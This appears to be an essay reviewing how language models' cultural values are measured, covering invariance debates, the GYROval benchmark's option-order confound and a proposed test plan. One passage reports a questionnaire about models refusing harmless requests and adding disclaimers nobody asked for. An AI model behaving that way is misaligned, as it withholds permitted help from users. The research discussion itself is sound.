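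Poor fit alone doesn't distinguish models from people, because broad personality-style questionnaires often fit poorly, as Contreras (2026) points out in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. A joint test of both groups is more informative. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested a four-factor questionnaire on real and simulated respondents together. The configural model, which is the least strict, narrowly missed acceptable fit, with a fit index of 0.894. The stricter models, which are needed to compare averages, fitted progressively worse. The simulated answers had roughly the right medians, so a study that checked only medians would have missed the problem.

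### The reply that strict invariance asks too much

Human surveys often fail these tests too. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, Rudnev (2016) recalls trying to test the index of self-expression values across countries and finding so much non-invariance that the statistical models would not converge. Didenko and colleagues cite a later analysis by Boris Sokolov of the closely related index of emancipative values, which measures support for freedom of choice and equal opportunities. He found that only its "pro-choice" part was equivalent across countries. If researchers still compare Sweden with Jordan, it may seem unfair to hold a language model to a higher standard.

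Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that invariance tests mislead. When two countries have different averages on a scale with fixed ends, arithmetic alone can change the correlations between answers. Suppose that in one country 95 per cent of people accept divorce and 70 per cent accept abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation can't exceed 0.35, because far fewer people reject divorce than abortion. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation could be 1. An invariance test may then fail even though everyone understood the questions the same way.

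In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel adds that researchers should judge an index by its links to things outside the questionnaire. A cost-of-living index, for example, is useful even if rents and food prices don't rise together. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answer that Welzel's team has not justified treating values this way, and that several of its key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel and two co-authors replied in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differing averages produce non-invariance.

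The way correlations are calculated explains some of the models' failures. If a model always rates homosexuality 10, its ratings don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. But answers crowded at one end of a scale only weaken a correlation, so they can't explain Meyer and colleagues' finding that models that agree more with one statement also agree more with its opposite.

Judging an index by how well it correlates with other measures is even less useful for models, because the known correlations are weak. The correlation in STONIC is low, and Didenko and colleagues cite two studies in which models' stated values correlated at most about 0.3 with their ratings of actions or their choices in a donation task. If an index isn't comparable between Sweden and Jordan, a model's distance from each also becomes harder to interpret. The failures in human data are a reason for more caution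 about the map, for models as well as for countries.

### Repairing survey tests

Khan and colleagues do not think evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. They recommend preregistration, which means publishing the questions, wording and planned analysis before collecting answers, so that nobody can pick the most flattering version afterwards. They also recommend *red-teaming*, in which other researchers try to overturn a result with reasonable changes to the method, as Khan and colleagues did in their "no preference" experiment.

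GYROval, published in September 2026, is one of the most thorough attempts to measure how robust such results are. Didenko and colleagues replaced survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible courses of action. They wrote one scenario for each combination of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles and eight aspects of the map's two axes. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges another person's behaviour. A model's score is the share of its answers that fall on the secular or the emancipative side, from 0 to 1.

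The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian ones, and ran each scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature. The researchers then ranked the models separately for each role, theme, language and temperature, and measured how closely the rankings agreed.

Their statistic, Kendall's W, runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings give 1/m on average, where m is the number of rankings. A value of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance for two languages but well above chance for four roles. An average correlation between pairs of rankings is easier to interpret:

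average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For the four roles on the emancipative axis, W was 0.740, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.653 between pairs of roles. A perfectly stable ranking would still score below 1 because each role has its own scenarios. The researchers estimated the attainable value by shuffling scenarios between roles, and did the same for themes. The table gives these estimates in brackets.

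| What changed | Emancipative axis | Secular axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.966 (1.000) | 0.989 (1.000) |
| Language | 0.901 (1.000) | 0.791 (1.000) |
| Theme | 0.592 (0.685) | 0.413 (0.436) |
| Role | 0.653 (0.798) | 0.347 (0.559) |

The rankings agreed more than chance would predict in every case, but mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both axes. In the middle, gpt-oss-120b fell from 4th to 18th on the secular axis when the role changed, and T-lite, a Russian model, rose from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis.

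The scores themselves shifted much more. Pooled over all the models, the share of secular or emancipative answers was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour. It also ranged from 0.549 for science scenarios to 0.756 for family scenarios. A score of 0.7 therefore means little unless we know the mix of scenarios that produced it.

Some models' scores varied much less between roles than others'. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2's scores had a range of 0.071 across roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's had a range of 0.461. Part of this variation comes from the scenarios, since each role had 28 per axis. With that number, a model that picks each side about half the time would typically show a range of about 0.19 by chance. The largest ranges are well above this, but smaller ones may not reflect the role at all.

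The main unsolved problem is the order of the options. Didenko and colleagues never reversed it in the main test, and among the 141 scenarios whose sides they could classify automatically, the secular or emancipative option came second in 129. A model that tends to pick the second option will therefore look more secular and emancipative than one that doesn't, in every role, theme and language, so the stable rankings could partly reflect that tendency. The second option was also longer on average, and more cautiously worded. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its sample size and effect sizes are missing from the records. The researchers plan to rerun some models with the options reversed.

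The same doubt applies to the evidence from inside five smaller models. Changing a model's internal activity along a direction linked to its choices reversed between 50 and 100 per cent of its answers. That direction may represent secular values, but the secular option was nearly always listed second, so the direction may instead represent "the second option".

GYROval also uses a single prompt template and has no human answers, so we can't tell whether 0.8 would be high for a person. Didenko and colleagues rightly refuse to place the models on the map of countries, because a share of answers and a country's position are in different units. Their results show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the emancipative side of these scenarios more than GPT-5 did, but not which of the two is closer to Japan.

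### Tests made for models

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving models human tests and build new ones based on how models actually differ. Anxiety may be meaningless for a model, and some traits that matter in models may have no human counterpart. They concede that basic questions are open, including whether a model counts as one respondent or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when developers replace them every few months. Researchers who study models have one advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training or prompt and see whether the score changes as the theory predicts.

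Contreras tried this approach in a preregistered study. He wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, since the answers formed five factors that reappeared when he split the data in half, and each factor had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

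Models' descriptions of themselves hardly predicted their behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them was 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was −0.14 for caution, the trait people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. Only wordiness showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and that could be chance because there were only 25 models.

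Writing questions about models' own behaviour therefore does not solve the problem if the model still has to describe itself. Researchers could report the results of a test of disclaimers and refusals instead of claiming that a model is close to Japan, but they could not use the test to check that claim, because there are no Japanese or Egyptian answers to compare with.

### Effects on users and communities

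A third approach is to study what happens when people use the models. Researchers could randomly assign people in Osaka to use one of two assistants for a month, for tasks such as writing to a landlord or settling a family disagreement. They could ask the users, and the people who received the letters, whether the advice suited the situation. They could also measure whether the users' opinions had changed.

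This avoids the hardest part of the invariance problem, because only people fill in the questionnaires. It also measures what most critics of Western bias care about. But such a study is slow, and developers may withdraw a model before the results appear. A more capable assistant could also win without being closer to local values, so the researchers would need to match the assistants on general quality or measure quality separately. Members of a community may also disagree about what good advice is. Survey tests remain useful for cheap, repeated checks if each one tests a precise claim.

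### A plan for testing one claim

Researchers first have to define the claim "model M is closer to Japan than model N". Here it means that when the models are asked about values in Japanese, M's default answers are closer than N's to those of adults in Japan. It does not mean that M is "more Japanese" or would give better advice in Japan.

The researchers choose 150 survey questions that make sense for a model. They use 50 to fix any problems with the prompts and keep the other 100 for the test. They develop the wording and scoring with data from a few countries other than Japan and the ten comparison countries. Japanese speakers write ten versions of each prompt and check that they mean the same thing. The researchers then publish the prompts, the exact model versions and the analysis.

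Each model answers all ten versions of a question in both option orders, with and without a neutral option. Sampling each combination five times at temperature 1 gives 200 answers per question (10 × 2 × 2 × 5). More samples would add little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which using 20 repeats instead of one raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, so extra money is better spent on new questions and wordings.

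A new sample of 1,000 adults in Japan answers the same questions, half of them with the neutral option. The researchers need this sample to compare the models' neutral answers with people's. The ten other countries need similar samples, or comparisons with them must use only the original survey format.

For each question, the researchers calculate the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and people's. M's lead is N's distance minus M's, averaged over the 100 questions. If the leads on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average has a standard error of 0.15/√100, or 0.015, and a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.03. The sample size is the number of questions, because 200 answers to one question still concern only one topic.

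Results for each country show whether the lead has anything to do with Japan. These figures are invented:

| Country | N's distance | M's distance | M's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Germany | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

M leads by 0.06 in Japan and by an average of 0.02 in the other three countries, so 0.04 of its lead is specific to Japan. If M led by 0.06 everywhere, it would probably just be giving more moderate or more varied answers. Its lead in South Korea suggests that part of the difference is regional.

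To judge whether a lead of 0.06 is large, the researchers also measure how far one Japanese respondent's answers are from those of the rest of the Japanese sample, and how far one German respondent's answers are from that sample. To compare models fairly with individuals, they draw one answer per question from each model and repeat the draw many times. If a typical German is only 0.03 further from the Japanese sample than a typical Japanese respondent is, a lead of 0.06 on this measure would be large.

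A separate team then tries to overturn the result by looking for wordings under which N wins. Japanese speakers who don't know the results judge whether each wording keeps the question's original meaning. The researchers report every accepted wording, including those that favour N.

The claim that M is closer than N to Japan would be false if the whole interval for M's lead lay below zero. If the interval included zero, the claim would remain undecided and the researchers would need to ask more questions. If M led with the options in one order and N led with them in the other, the result would depend on that order, and the researchers could not call either model closer. If M's lead were clearly no larger in Japan than elsewhere, M might be closer to people in general, but the researchers would have to drop any suggestion that it had a particular affinity with Japan.
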